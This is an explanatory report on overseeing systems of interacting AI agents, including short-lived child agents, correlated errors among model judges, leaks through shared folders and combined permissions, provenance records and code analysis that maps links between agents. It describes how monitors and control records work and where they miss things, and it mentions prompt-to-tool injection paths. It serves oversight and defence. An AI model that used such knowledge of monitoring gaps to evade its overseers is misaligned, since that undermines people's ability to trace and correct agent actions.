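# Tracking relationships among interacting AI agents for oversight, including agents created for a single task

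## AI agents, the links between them, and agents created for one task

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. On each turn, the model plans a step, acts through a tool (such as a search, a command or a file edit) and receives the result. The loop continues until the model marks the task as done or something stops it. Companies use agents to write code, read documents and answer customers. The people who oversee these agents usually begin with a list of each agent's name, owner, purpose and permissions. The list works well enough while each agent works alone, but less well once agents create other agents, instruct them and rely on their results, because an error in one agent can then cause harm through another. Many of the agents also exist for only seconds or minutes and may never be listed.

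### Agents, specifications and instances

The loop separates an agent from other uses of a language model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, does not count a system without the loop as an agent. By this definition, a script that sends a fixed series of prompts is not an agent. The framework divides an agent into three parts: the model, the harness and the scaffold. The model does the planning. The harness is the software that runs the loop. It turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back, and it can hold an action until a person approves it. The scaffold is further software that gives the model its tools, memory and services.

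A specification is the model, instructions, tools and settings used to start agents of one kind. An instance is one running agent with its own context, which is the text the model is working from at that moment (its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of its tools). Many instances with the same specification can behave differently because their contexts differ.

In coding tools, a helper agent's specification is often a short text file that developers keep with their code. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) counted 450 such specifications in 131 code repositories. Most repositories had one or two, and the most in any repository was 17. The number of specifications is a poor guide to the number of agents that run, because a single hard task can produce more than a hundred instances.

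### Links

A link is any channel through which one agent can affect another. Reid and colleagues give as examples a structured request from one program to another, a message in ordinary language, and a file system that both agents read and write. A parent agent is also linked to any child agent it creates, because what the parent writes into the child's instructions shapes what the child does.

Links through a shared medium, such as a file system or a common memory, are easy to overlook because neither agent addresses the other. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* contrasts two Anthropic products. Instances in Claude's research tool work on separate subtasks without changing a shared environment, whereas each instance of Claude Code, a coding agent, can change the repository that other instances are editing.

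Coordination failures among agents are common. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,062 runs of three coding agents that could create sub-agents: OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code. They found 804 coordination failures in 650 of the runs. The largest group, with 213 failures, was concurrent writes, in which agents made conflicting edits to the same files or overwrote one another's work. The developers in those runs knew that the agents shared a workspace, but agents can also affect one another through links that nobody declared.

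### How a run creates and discards agents

Earlier multi-agent tools fixed the number of agents, their roles and their order of work before a run began. In current coding tools, the parent agent decides these during the run. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), Codex gives the model tools to start a child agent, send it input, resume it, wait for it and close it. The model decides when to start a child and what task to give it. OpenCode, another coding agent, lets the model choose among several kinds of specialist agent whose permissions the developers have already set. An overseer therefore cannot diagram every agent in a Codex run beforehand, as they could for a fixed workflow.

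In one run that Li and colleagues describe, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a command-line program for processing biological sequences, from its documentation and a copy it could run. The parent agent first worked alone, trying out the original program and writing the code that all the commands would share. After 17.5 minutes, it divided 22 commands into 20 assignments and submitted them as one batch. All 20 child agents started within 11 seconds.

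Each child had its own context, built from a common template and its assignment: the source files to write, the shared interface, and an instruction to compare its output with the original program's. A child can also have fewer tools than its parent. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a system in which the children that explore code can only read files. In an early version, children had all the parent's tools, and conflicts arose when parent and child tried to update the same to-do list.

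Each child then runs its own loop and sends a result to the parent when it finishes. Normally the parent collects the results, combines and tests them, and no longer needs the children. In the seqtk run, two children reported back after about five and nine minutes of work, but the parent was waiting for the whole batch and had assumed a two-hour limit, well past the 40-minute deadline. The deadline cut off the other 18 children, the parent never ran its final tests, and the rebuilt program passed 92 of 440 official tests.

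Five of those 18 children had already written source files into the shared workspace. Their work went into the submitted program even though they never reported finishing it, so anyone reconstructing the run from the reports the parent received would miss them.

Even when nothing goes wrong, the parent sees little of what a child does. According to *Subagents*, a page of the database company ClickHouse's product documentation, the parent receives the final answer but none of the intermediate steps. The parent therefore may not be able to tell from the answer whether the child looked up a figure or guessed it. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) describes more contact in Codex, where a child works on the same files as its parent and the parent can send it further work after it reports. The child still has its own separate conversation, which outlasts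 the child only if the surrounding software has stored it. Such storage is feasible, since Li and colleagues collected the complete record of every child in their study.

### Why developers use children

Developers give two main reasons for delegating subtasks to child agents. Several children can work at the same time, and each subtask gets a clean context. The second reason has some experimental support. Lyu and colleagues observed that a single agent in a long session tends to keep making small edits to the same code with little improvement, which is known as context rot. They handed such an agent's code to a chain of new sessions, each starting with an empty conversation, as a child does. The new sessions made faster early progress than a resumed session on all three tasks and with both model generations tested. However, Lyu and colleagues tested only those three tasks and had picked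 hard ones. Delegating also keeps long searches and bulky tool output out of the parent's context.

The evidence that parallel work helps is limited. Li and colleagues ran 354 tasks with and without child agents and found that the average run took longer with children in 14 of 15 combinations of agent and benchmark. In the 366 cases that an agent solved both with and without children, it finished sooner with children in 102. Agents with children used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens, the units of text by which providers charge, as a single agent. Quality improved mainly on the longest tasks. On short bug fixes, Claude Code solved 59% of the tasks with children and 83% without them. Lyu and colleagues tested randomly drawn tasks and found that children raised the share of tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. They also found that the benefit on hard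 tasks shrank with newer models, which check more of their own work unprompted.

Developers may come to use child agents more sparingly. For now, a user of Codex or Claude Code can enable them with one sentence, and the agents tend to create more of them on harder tasks. Across three agents, Li and colleagues counted an average of 6.7 children per run on easy tasks and 15.8 on hard ones. On the hard tasks of LoopsBench, the benchmark with the longest tasks in their study, Claude Code created about 134 children per task, with a peak of about 25 running at once, so a person checking at the busiest moment would have seen fewer than a fifth of them.

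### How common such systems are

Outside software development, few organisations seem to have built systems of this kind. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurance, financial services and start-ups that supply agents. They reported that, as of mid-2026, organisations had several agents each but rarely designed them to coordinate. Where a customer-facing system had more than one component, a router typically passed the query to a specialist, and often only one agent was active at a time. Coding tools were the main exception. The report also notes that agents working for different employees may interact through shared documents, calendars or code, which links them even if nobody planned it.

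This evidence is thin, since the report's acknowledgements list only ten people consulted on industry practice. But it fits with an Anthropic study covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, in which software engineering accounted for close to half of agents' tool calls.

The scale is quite different inside an AI developer. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The number comes from Anthropic's own *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published that September, and also appears in Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The figure is consistent with the consultations, because research and engineering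 at such a company largely falls under the coding exception.

Neither news report divides the 30,000 into parent and child agents or gives their lifetimes. Without lifetimes, the figure doesn't show how many agents Anthropic's staff are accountable for. The day's total would be 30,000 if every agent ran all day, but 28.8 million if each ran for 90 seconds.

The company document *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. It also reports that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

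### An insurer with 2,000 short-lived agents a day

In a hypothetical example, an insurer has three long-lived agents. The intake agent reads incoming claims and opens a record for each, the assessment agent works out what the insurer owes, and the payment agent sends the money. All three run on the same base model and read and write the same claims file.

The insurer handles 500 claims a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, or one about every 173 seconds. For each claim the assessment agent creates four children. One reads the policy, another the invoices, another the customer's earlier claims and the last the photographs of the damage. Each child runs on the same base model, lives for 90 seconds and returns a short finding, after which the assessment agent discards it. That makes 2,000 short-lived agents a day. The average number alive at any moment is the number created per day multiplied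 by the lifetime and divided by the length of the day, both in seconds:

2,000 × 90 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 2.1

If the four children start together, a person who checks at a random moment finds four running a little more than half the time and none otherwise. A screen of running agents would show about five entries on average, including the three permanent agents. Yet by midnight 2,003 agents have acted, and the children have worked a combined 50 hours.

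The links between agents are as easy to miss as the child agents. The assessment agent has a visible link to each child agent, because it wrote the child's instructions and received its finding. The intake agent and the payment agent never exchange a message, but a wrong entry that the intake agent makes in the claims file can change what the payment agent pays.

### What an overseer has to answer

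Suppose the payment agent sends a customer ten times the amount due just after midnight, and a staff member notices at nine in the morning. By then, the four child agents that worked on the claim have been gone for almost nine hours.

The employee needs to know what caused the payment. A child agent may have misread an invoice, the assessment agent may have combined four correct findings badly, the intake agent's record may be wrong, or the payment agent may have made the error. Reid and colleagues call finding the cause "attribution", and they warn that some failures have no single faulty agent.

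The employee also has to find out whose authority the agents were using and whether it covered a payment of that size. An agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation it works for, and a parent agent that creates a child agent passes on some of its own authority.

The fault may also have affected other claims, depending on its source. If it came from a single misread invoice, perhaps nothing else was affected. If it came from the base model, the claims file or the instructions that every child agent receives, it may have affected all of the roughly 190 claims the insurer has handled since midnight, and the 750 or so child agents that worked on them.

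The employee must also work out how to stop it. During the investigation, a new claim arrives about every three minutes. Halting the payment agent prevents the money from being paid out, but the assessment agent keeps creating four more child agents for every claim.

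## Why a list of agents is not enough

The insurer's inventory, or list of agents, would include all three of its permanent agents, but it would not show that the intake agent's entries reach the payment agent through the claims file. A relationship map would show this, because it is a dated record of agents, the links between them and their dependencies, meaning the other agents, models, tools and data sources that each agent's behaviour relies on.

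Reid and colleagues argue that failures in a system of agents cannot be broken down into failures of individual agents, so an organisation has to govern the system as a whole. The case for maps rests on this claim. If it is right, two systems can have identical inventories and very different risks. Two constructed cases show how this could happen, and several experiments give an idea of how often it does.

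### Three agents that vote

Suppose the insurer has three agents judge whether each claim is genuine and follows the majority. Each agent is wrong on 10% of claims. The majority is wrong when two of the agents err or when all three do. If the agents err independently, the probability of that is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. At 500 claims a day, the vote produces 14 wrong decisions where a single agent would produce 50. Now suppose that all three agents run on one base model, and that any claim which misleads one of them misleads the others. The majority is then wrong 10% of the time, and the second and third agents add nothing but cost. The inventory contains the same three agents with the same three error rates in both cases.

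The true figure could lie outside that range. If each agent erred on a different tenth of the claims, the majority would never be wrong. If errors always came in pairs, with each of the three possible pairs failing together on 5% of claims, each agent would still have an error rate of 10%, but the majority would be wrong 15% of the time. The same individual error rates can therefore produce a majority error rate anywhere from 0 to 15%, depending on how errors overlap across the group.

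Adding a column for the base model would show which agents share one, but not how strongly their errors overlap. A shared base model is a common dependency, meaning something several agents rely on, so one fault in it can affect them all. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an earlier report from the Gradient Institute, describes a shared base model as the status quo, because making agents different takes resources and gives up the benefits of standardisation. An overseer could sort the list by model to find the agents at risk, but agents on different models can share errors too.

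### How far different models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each pair of models on two public leaderboards chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose at random among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, it was 42%, compared with 12.7%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A list of agents with a column for the base model would show these as two separate models.

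Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. That rate matters when there are many options, because scattered errors would split the vote. It doesn't quite fit a yes-or-no vote, where two wrong answers are always the same. The relevant measure there is how often both models are wrong at once.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how much language models' errors overlap when they judge which of two responses is better. The strongest panel combined GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies. The judges averaged 92% accuracy on 400 pairs of responses, or 32 errors each. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been wrong on about 7 pairs, but it was wrong on about 27. The correlation between the judges' errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means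 that they always err together.

On a second set of 300 pairs, the same panel's majority vote was right 68% of the time, while its average judge was right 71% of the time. Voting can do worse than the average judge only if two judges err together more often than one errs alone.

Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation into an effective number of independent judges. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, the formula is

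n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

This gives 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4, for the three judges above, and 3.5 for a panel of ten judges built from smaller open-weight models with a correlation of 0.21. Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. Frontier judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Gemini models from Google. The effective number summarises how much independent information the panel supplies and does not predict the accuracy of its vote. Adding five weaker open-weight judges to a panel of six frontier judges doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%.

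Larger panels also make correlated errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The majority answer was right on 72.0% of the questions, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right on about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one would be expected from independent errors. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

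Models would fail together just because some questions are harder than others. Kohli controlled for difficulty and found that it explained 7% of the gap when the questions were sorted into three levels and 14% when they were sorted into ten. The benchmark is awkward, however, because the correct answer is whatever most of 100 people chose, and a third of the questions came from those on which people disagreed most. Results on legal questions are consistent with Kohli's. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, and the best single model was right 90.5% of the time.

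All of these studies measured models answering test questions. Agents with different instructions, tools and documents may share fewer errors, or more, so the insurer could not take its own figure from these studies. It would have to run its three agents on the same set of claims with known answers and count how often the majority was wrong. For a fixed panel, this test is a better guide than a map because it measures the majority's error rate directly. The test is harder to apply when a parent agent decides during the run which children to create, since nobody can test every combination in advance.

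### Customer records and outside email

In the second constructed case, one agent can read customer records but cannot send anything outside the company, while another can send outside email but cannot open the records. An auditor who checks the inventory entry by entry finds nothing wrong with either agent, and neither can leak a record unless the two are linked.

Suppose both agents have access to a shared folder. The first saves a summary of customer complaints there, including names and account numbers. The second, asked to brief a supplier, attaches the newest file in the folder, which is that summary. The company has leaked customer data to the supplier, although both agents stayed within their permissions and no entry in the inventory has changed.

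An overseer could search the inventory for dangerous combinations, but would find too many. A company with 20 agents that read records and 30 that send email has 600 such pairs, most of which may have no way of reaching each other. The search would also miss a third agent that has neither permission and only summarises text, even though it could carry the data from one to the other.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue more generally that steps can be permitted individually but break a rule together. In their first example, a single agent reads a database and then sends an external email. Each step is permitted and looks harmless, but the sequence may be a leak. Their example with two agents is a bank whose advisory and trading sides must not share certain information. The advisory agent looks at data on a pending deal and then gives a task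 to the trading agent. Neither agent breaks a rule on its own, but the exchange breaches the barrier between the two sides.

They write a policy as a function

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where A is the agent with its registered attributes, P is the path of steps it has taken so far, s* is the action it proposes to take next, and Σ is a record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy. Ordinary access control is a special case that looks only at the agent and the type of action.

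A list of agents is enough to check three of their eight example policies, because those three depend only on the agent's attributes: whether its definition has changed since registration, whether its documentation is complete, and whether it is running within permitted hours. Checking the other five requires the path, and two of those also require the organisation-wide record.

This is an argument, and Kaptein and colleagues state that they offer no implementation or experimental results. Kaptein and Khan are also affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing a system of the type they recommend. They argue for recording paths, which is different from drawing a map. A map can show in advance that customer data could reach the emailing agent, but only a record of the steps can establish whether it did.

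Tracking paths also leaves gaps. One example policy scores an outgoing message by the most sensitive data the task has accessed so far. In the folder case, if the emailing agent were working on a separate task, its message would score zero unless the file came with a sensitivity label. Kaptein and colleagues list as an open problem what information should pass back when one agent delegates to another.

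A company could instead filter outgoing email. The filter might well catch the account numbers even if no one knew about the folder, but it would be less likely to catch a paraphrase. Kaptein and colleagues note that a filter can recognise a social security number but not that a message was sent after confidential deal data was read.

For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten practitioners and AI governance experts. One, who works in healthcare, described a similar worry, explaining that an agent often runs with the access rights of the person who created it. If someone cleared to see patient records shares such an agent with a colleague who is not cleared, the colleague can get at the records through the agent. An inventory that lists only the agent's own permissions would not reveal this. The interviewee was describing a risk, and Elsayed and Jones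 do not report how often such leaks occur.

### The order in which agents act

The most direct experimental test of the claim is in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026). The paper is mostly a position statement, but it includes an experiment that keeps the list of agents constant and changes only the topology, meaning which agents see which others' output, in what order, and how the system combines the results.

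They generated 5,760 synthetic credit applications, covering every combination of a fixed set of incomes, credit scores, loan sizes and personal characteristics. Four agents assessed each application: a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. All four ran on the same model with fixed instructions. In the sequential version, each agent saw the application and everything the earlier agents had written, and the last agent made the decision. Four agents can act in 24 orders.

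With Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, the approval rate ranged from 36.4% to 95.4% depending on the order of the agents. The most lenient order approved about 3,400 more applications than the strictest, from the same set. With the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, the range was 71.5% to 93.2%. Approval rates tended to be lower when the risk manager went first and higher when the data scientist did. An inventory would be identical for all 24 orders, and so would a map that recorded only which agents were connected, so the map also has to include the direction and sequence of the links.

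In a second arrangement, the four agents assessed each application without seeing one another's work, and a fifth acted as judge. This removed the effect of order, but with the small model the system approved 98% of applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores. With the larger model, it approved 75% of applications with low scores and 90% of those with high scores.

In Bajaj and colleagues' results, topology clearly affected safety, but so did the model, so the results don't support their conclusion that topology determines safety and the model does not. Moving to the larger model cut the spread between agent orders from 59 percentage points to 22 and restored the judge's ability to tell good risks from bad. The narrower spread also counts against their argument that larger models make the problem worse, which they base on later agents almost never overturning the first agent's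 decision.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the numbers. The paper's main text gives smaller ranges than its appendix, with approval rates from 67% to above 95% for the small model and a spread of 14 points for the large ones. The models are much less advanced than those now in use, and Bajaj and colleagues acknowledge that real applications are messier than synthetic ones. Even so, the experiment shows that a list of agents, even with their models and instructions, can be far from enough to predict the outcome.

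### A map needs a list first

Most of the practitioners Elsayed and Jones interviewed wanted an inventory first. "You have to start with a catalog, because the rest is very complex," one said. They also asked for dependency graphs showing the agents and tools connected to a given agent, then the ones connected to those, so that staff could judge how far a failure might spread.

This is evidence of demand for such graphs, but little evidence of whether they work. Elsayed and Jones also surveyed 370 executives, but the results they report are about other measures. Of the executives, 80% rated automatic blocking of policy violations as critical or highly critical, and 76% said the same of audit trails. Both Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and they thank the company's governance experts for insights that informed the findings.

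Many organisations do not yet have a list of their agents. In a survey reported in the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), only 21% of organisations kept a real-time inventory of their agents. Another 32% had records that were not updated in real time, 32% planned to build an inventory within a year, 8% had none and 9% were unsure. Only 28% could reliably trace agents' actions to a person or system in all their environments. Strata, the identity-software company that commissioned the survey, has an interest in findings that show large gaps.

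The percentages may be inaccurate, but the order of work they imply is sensible. An overseer cannot record a link between two agents without knowing that both exist. An organisation with no inventory should therefore build one first, though inventories tend to miss short-lived agents.

A list of agents and a map of their relationships also overlap. Elsayed and Jones propose an "agent card" for each agent that records its owner, permissions and autonomy level, and the tools and other entities it interacts with. If that last field is filled in correctly on every card, the inventory already contains much of a map, and software can draw the rest. The objection applies to lists that treat each agent separately, which is how owners, purposes and permissions are usually recorded.

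### When a list is enough

Maps cost money to make and soon go out of date. In the seqtk run, Kimi Code created 20 child agents in 11 seconds, adding at least 20 links. Nobody could update a diagram by hand that quickly. Mapping specifications instead of instances makes the task much smaller. The insurer's 2,003 agents a day reduce to seven entries (three permanent agents and four kinds of child), which change only when a developer changes the system. Tools that extract dependencies from code can reduce the work further. But none of these studies compares organisations with and without maps, so the benefit is still only inferred from the ways lists fail.

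The inference does not hold for some systems. Reid and colleagues note that when a customer-service router hands a query to a specialist agent, it passes on the whole of the original context. Because the specialist has that context and only one agent is active at a time, there is little room for misunderstanding, and the system's owner would learn almost nothing new from a map of the agents' relationships.

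Running one agent at a time is not enough to make a system manageable, though. The sequential credit agents also worked one at a time, and their order changed the result by up to 59 points. A fixed sequence is manageable because the organisation can test it as a single unit and rely on the test result until somebody changes the order, the instructions or the model.

The cases and experiments above suggest that a list will usually do if all of the following are true:

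- Each agent handles its task alone, or the agents follow a fixed sequence that the organisation has tested as a whole.
- No agent can create other agents.
- Agents cannot change files, memory or other material that other agents use, apart from the output they pass along a tested sequence.
- No decision treats agreement between agents as independent confirmation, unless the organisation has measured how often they are wrong together.
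- No two agents have permissions that would be dangerous in combination, or the organisation has made sure that nothing can pass between them.

The list should still include each agent's base model and data sources, so that when one of these fails, an overseer can find every agent that relies on it.

A router with a few specialist agents that can only read company documents would meet these conditions. The insurer's system does not meet the second and third because of its child agents and shared claims file.

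## Deciding what to record and mapping it before a system runs

The insurer's overseers have to decide what to record before they can draw a map. The employee asked what caused the midnight payment, on whose authority it was made, how far the fault had spread and how to stop it. Those questions are a reasonable guide, and six relations cover them.

### Six relations to record

| Relation | Direction | Start and end | How to observe it | Question it helps answer |
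|---|---|---|---|---|
| Created by | Child to parent | From the child's creation until it stops | Log of the software that starts agents | Where did this agent come from, and what else did its parent create? |
| Delegated to | Agent giving the task to agent receiving it | From the handoff until the task ends or the authority expires | Permissions issued with the task | Whose authority did the agent use, and did it cover this action? |
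| Sends information to | Sender to receiver | Time of each message or, on a map made in advance, the period when the channel is open | Code that connects the agents; message logs | How could an error have reached this agent? |
| Shares a medium with | Agent that writes to agent that reads | From the first write to the last read | Access permissions; file and database logs | Which agents can affect each other without exchanging messages? |
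| Relies on the same model or supplier | Each agent to the model or supplier | Period in which the agent uses that version | Configuration; the supplier's notices | Which agents could fail together? |
| Answers to | Agent to person | From the person's appointment until someone takes over | The organisation's own register | Who has to explain the outcome, and who can order a stop? |

Creation and delegation often happen at the same moment, but either relation can exist without the other. An agent can delegate a task to an agent that somebody else created, and a child agent can keep running after its authority has expired. An overseer who records only one of the two relations would miss such cases.

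Files outlast the agents that write them, as in the seqtk run, so an agent can affect another that starts after the first has stopped. A map that links two agents only while both have access to a shared folder would miss this. It is safer to make the folder a node and record the dates of each agent's access separately.

Making the base model a node also greatly reduces the number of links. If the insurer linked every pair of agents that share the model, one day's 2,003 agents would need 2,005,003 links. Linking each agent to the model takes 2,003 links and gives the same information.

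Published advice to companies covers part of the table. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP04 Implement organizational agent portfolio management and governance at scale* recommends a catalogue that lists each agent's owning team, the agents and systems that call it, and the agents, tools and services it calls. KuppingerCole, an analyst firm, also recommends recording who delegated authority to the agent and which data the agent can access. Neither source mentions shared base models.

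Some links on a map will be more reliable than others. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes links by origin. Software may record a link as it happens, a person or model may infer it afterwards, or the agent may report it itself, which the survey considers the weakest evidence. The survey also points out that a log of a child agent's message cannot show whether the outcome would have been different without it. Somebody has to infer that, for example by replaying the run with the message removed. An overseer who stores the origin with each link can later tell which links were recorded, inferred or self-reported.

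### Specifications, runs and instances

An agent node can represent a specification, a run or an instance. If handling one claim counts as a run, a day at the insurer produces seven specification nodes, 500 run nodes or 2,003 instance nodes.

Specifications are useful for design decisions, such as which kinds of agent may write to the claims file and who answers for them. Runs are more useful for finding out which customers a fault affected. If the invoice reader had faulty instructions between two and five in the morning, the insurer needs a list of the 62 or 63 claims it handled during that time. Finding the cause of a single wrong payment usually requires looking at instances, because three of the four child agents on that claim may have done their work correctly.

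The insurer can have all three if each instance's record identifies its run and the version of the specification it started from. Only the specifications exist before the system runs, so an overseer can map only those in advance.

Links need dates because the system changes. If a developer rewrites the invoice reader's instructions at eight in the morning and the employee opens the map an hour later to investigate the midnight payment, an undated map shows the new instructions, which no agent had at midnight. With start and end dates on every entry, the employee can see the map as it was when the payment went out.

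Timestamps also rule out false paths. Suppose the assessment agent writes an amount in the claims file at 00:04, the payment agent pays it at 00:06, and the intake agent changes the customer's record at 00:10. Without the times, the change to the record looks like a possible cause of the payment. Timestamps can't confirm a path, though, because an earlier event need not have influenced a later one. For this reason, Wang, Zhang and colleagues leave time order out of their list of relations and store it only as timestamps.

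### The PROV vocabulary and its extension to AI agents

An organisation can take terms for these records from *PROV-DM* (2013), published by the web standards consortium W3C. It provides a general vocabulary for provenance, the history of how something came about, with three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a file. An activity, such as reading an invoice, takes place over a period. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's actions. Agents can be people, organisations or software, so the insurer's claims manager is also an agent in this vocabulary.

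A PROV agent can also be an entity, which lets a record describe where the agent itself came from. For one of the insurer's invoice readers, the record might contain four statements:

- `wasGeneratedBy(invoice-reader-212, assess-claim-212, 10:00:05)`
- `wasAssociatedWith(read-invoices-212, invoice-reader-212, instructions-v3)`
- `actedOnBehalfOf(invoice-reader-212, assessment-agent, read-invoices-212)`
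- `wasInvalidatedBy(invoice-reader-212, assess-claim-212, 10:01:35)`

The generation and invalidation times give the child's lifetime of 90 seconds. The association records what the child did and the plan it followed, which was version 3 of its instructions. The delegation statement, `actedOnBehalfOf`, has no field for time, but it can refer to an activity, and activities have start and end times. If the child's authority could outlast the activity, the insurer would have to add an expiry time as an extra attribute. Under W3C's definition, the delegating agent keeps some responsibility for the outcome.

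PROV can also express a link through a shared file. An entity has fixed aspects, so the insurer can treat each changed version of the claims file as a new entity. If the intake agent's work generated version 5 and the payment agent's work used it, the record connects the two agents even if they exchanged no message. This connection does not prove that the payment depended on the change. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it. The activity used that paint and produced a painting, but the painting does not derive from the paint.

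*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that following the delegation statements from agent to agent reconstructs the whole chain of authority. It also warns that a run with several child agents and thousands of retrieved documents produces a graph that takes a lot of time and resources to search. It suggests, among other things, keeping full detail for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest.

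PROV is older than today's AI agents and has no terms for prompts or language models. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) add these terms in *PROV-AGENT*. They make the AI agent a subtype of PROV agent and define types for a tool run, a model call, the prompt, the response, and the model with its settings. Each tool run points to the model calls that informed it, and each response points to the agent responsible. The researchers built this into Flowcept, an open-source program that records a tool's inputs and outputs once a developer marks the tool in the code. A software wrapper around the model records the prompts and responses.

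Their example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Before each layer, a physics model predicts the results of several possible control decisions, and an agent that calls GPT-4o chooses one. Each choice feeds into the next layer's decision, so an early mistake can spread through the whole part. Souza and colleagues show how a user could start from a bad decision and retrieve the prompt and response behind it. The user could then trace the data back to the first sensor reading and follow the decision forward to every later layer it influenced.

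Souza and colleagues call this evaluation preliminary. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was not ready, so they used a workflow that imitates it. They do not report how complete the records were or how much the recording slowed the system. The example has no child agents, and the software stored only an identifier and a name for each agent, although the vocabulary has room for version details. They have shown that the vocabulary can express the links in one fairly simple system, but they have not tested it with hundreds of short-lived agents.

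PROV's relation names are in the past tense because they describe what has happened. An organisation that uses them in a map made before the system runs therefore has to mark which links are only possible.

### Reading links from code

Developers state many of the possible links in their code. They often build agents with a software library called a framework, and list the tools an agent can use or the other agents it can hand work to. Ordinary code analysis traces which functions call which, and can miss these links because the framework makes the connection itself.

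*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that recovers such links without running the agents. In its main example, a research agent can search the web and an operations agent can send email. The code lets the research agent hand work to the operations agent, gives the run a stored session that both can use, and requires approval before any email is sent. An inventory would list web search and email under separate agents, whereas AgentFlow's graph shows a path from web search to email that includes the approval step.

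AgentFlow builds the graph in three stages. It first looks for 143 constructs from five frameworks, such as the command that defines an agent or declares a handoff. It traces each name back to its definition, so that an entry in an agent's tool list leads to the actual tool. It then links each agent to its instructions, model, tools, memory and any approval rules. Finally, it links agents to each other, both through explicit connections such as handoffs and messages and through shared memory. If one agent writes to a store and another reads from it, AgentFlow draws a path through the store.

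The finished graph has three types of link. Component links show what each agent consists of, control links show what it can trigger, and data links show where information can flow. AgentFlow includes every link it identifies as possible from the code. This is mostly an advantage for oversight, but it means the graph can contain paths that no run ever takes.

Wang, Hou and colleagues collected 5,399 Python projects from GitHub. On a sample of 60, they compared AgentFlow with two existing tools, Agent-Wiz and Agentic Radar. AgentFlow analysed 59 of the projects and found 738 agents. Agent-Wiz found 284, and Agentic Radar, which failed on 29 projects, found 149. AgentFlow found a median of 28 links per project, compared with two for Agentic Radar and none for Agent-Wiz. Across the full collection, AgentFlow took a median of about 14 seconds per project.

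A higher count does not show that the links are correct, since a program that invented links would also get a high count. Two of the researchers compared AgentFlow's graphs with the source code, but the paper gives no error rate for the graphs. It does give one for using the graphs to find places where text in a prompt could influence a powerful tool, such as one that runs commands or sends data out. AgentFlow reported such risks in 238 projects. The researchers checked 100 reports and found that 73 were real. In 25 of the other 27, the path existed but AgentFlow had misjudged what the tool at the end could do, for example by treating a tool that only reads files as dangerous.

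The path was valid in 98 of the 100 reports, but these paths ran from prompts to tools, so the check is weak evidence about links between agents. The researchers also examined 100 agents that had powerful tools but no reported risk. In nine of them, AgentFlow had missed a real risk. It tended to miss risks where developers had written their own code to coordinate agents or attached tools while the program was running.

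### Bills of materials for agents

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, so that a company can check whether it uses one with a known flaw. Several researchers want an equivalent for agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) would add the model, the system prompt, the initial memory and the connected tool servers. Users of a closed model cannot inspect its weights, so they have to rely on a certificate from the provider to identify the version. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) would leave packages and models to existing bills of materials and record the authority an agent has over them. Before approving a release, reviewers could then compare two versions and see what authority the agent had gained.

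For mapping, what matters is whether a bill of materials includes links. Wang, Hou and colleagues ran AgentFlow and three existing tools on 100 projects:

| Tool | Components | Of which agents | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusera | 3,615 | None | None |
| Drako | 971 | 141 | Unclear |
| Cisco | 141 | 17 | 22 |
| AgentFlow | 2,295 | 784 | 1,008 |

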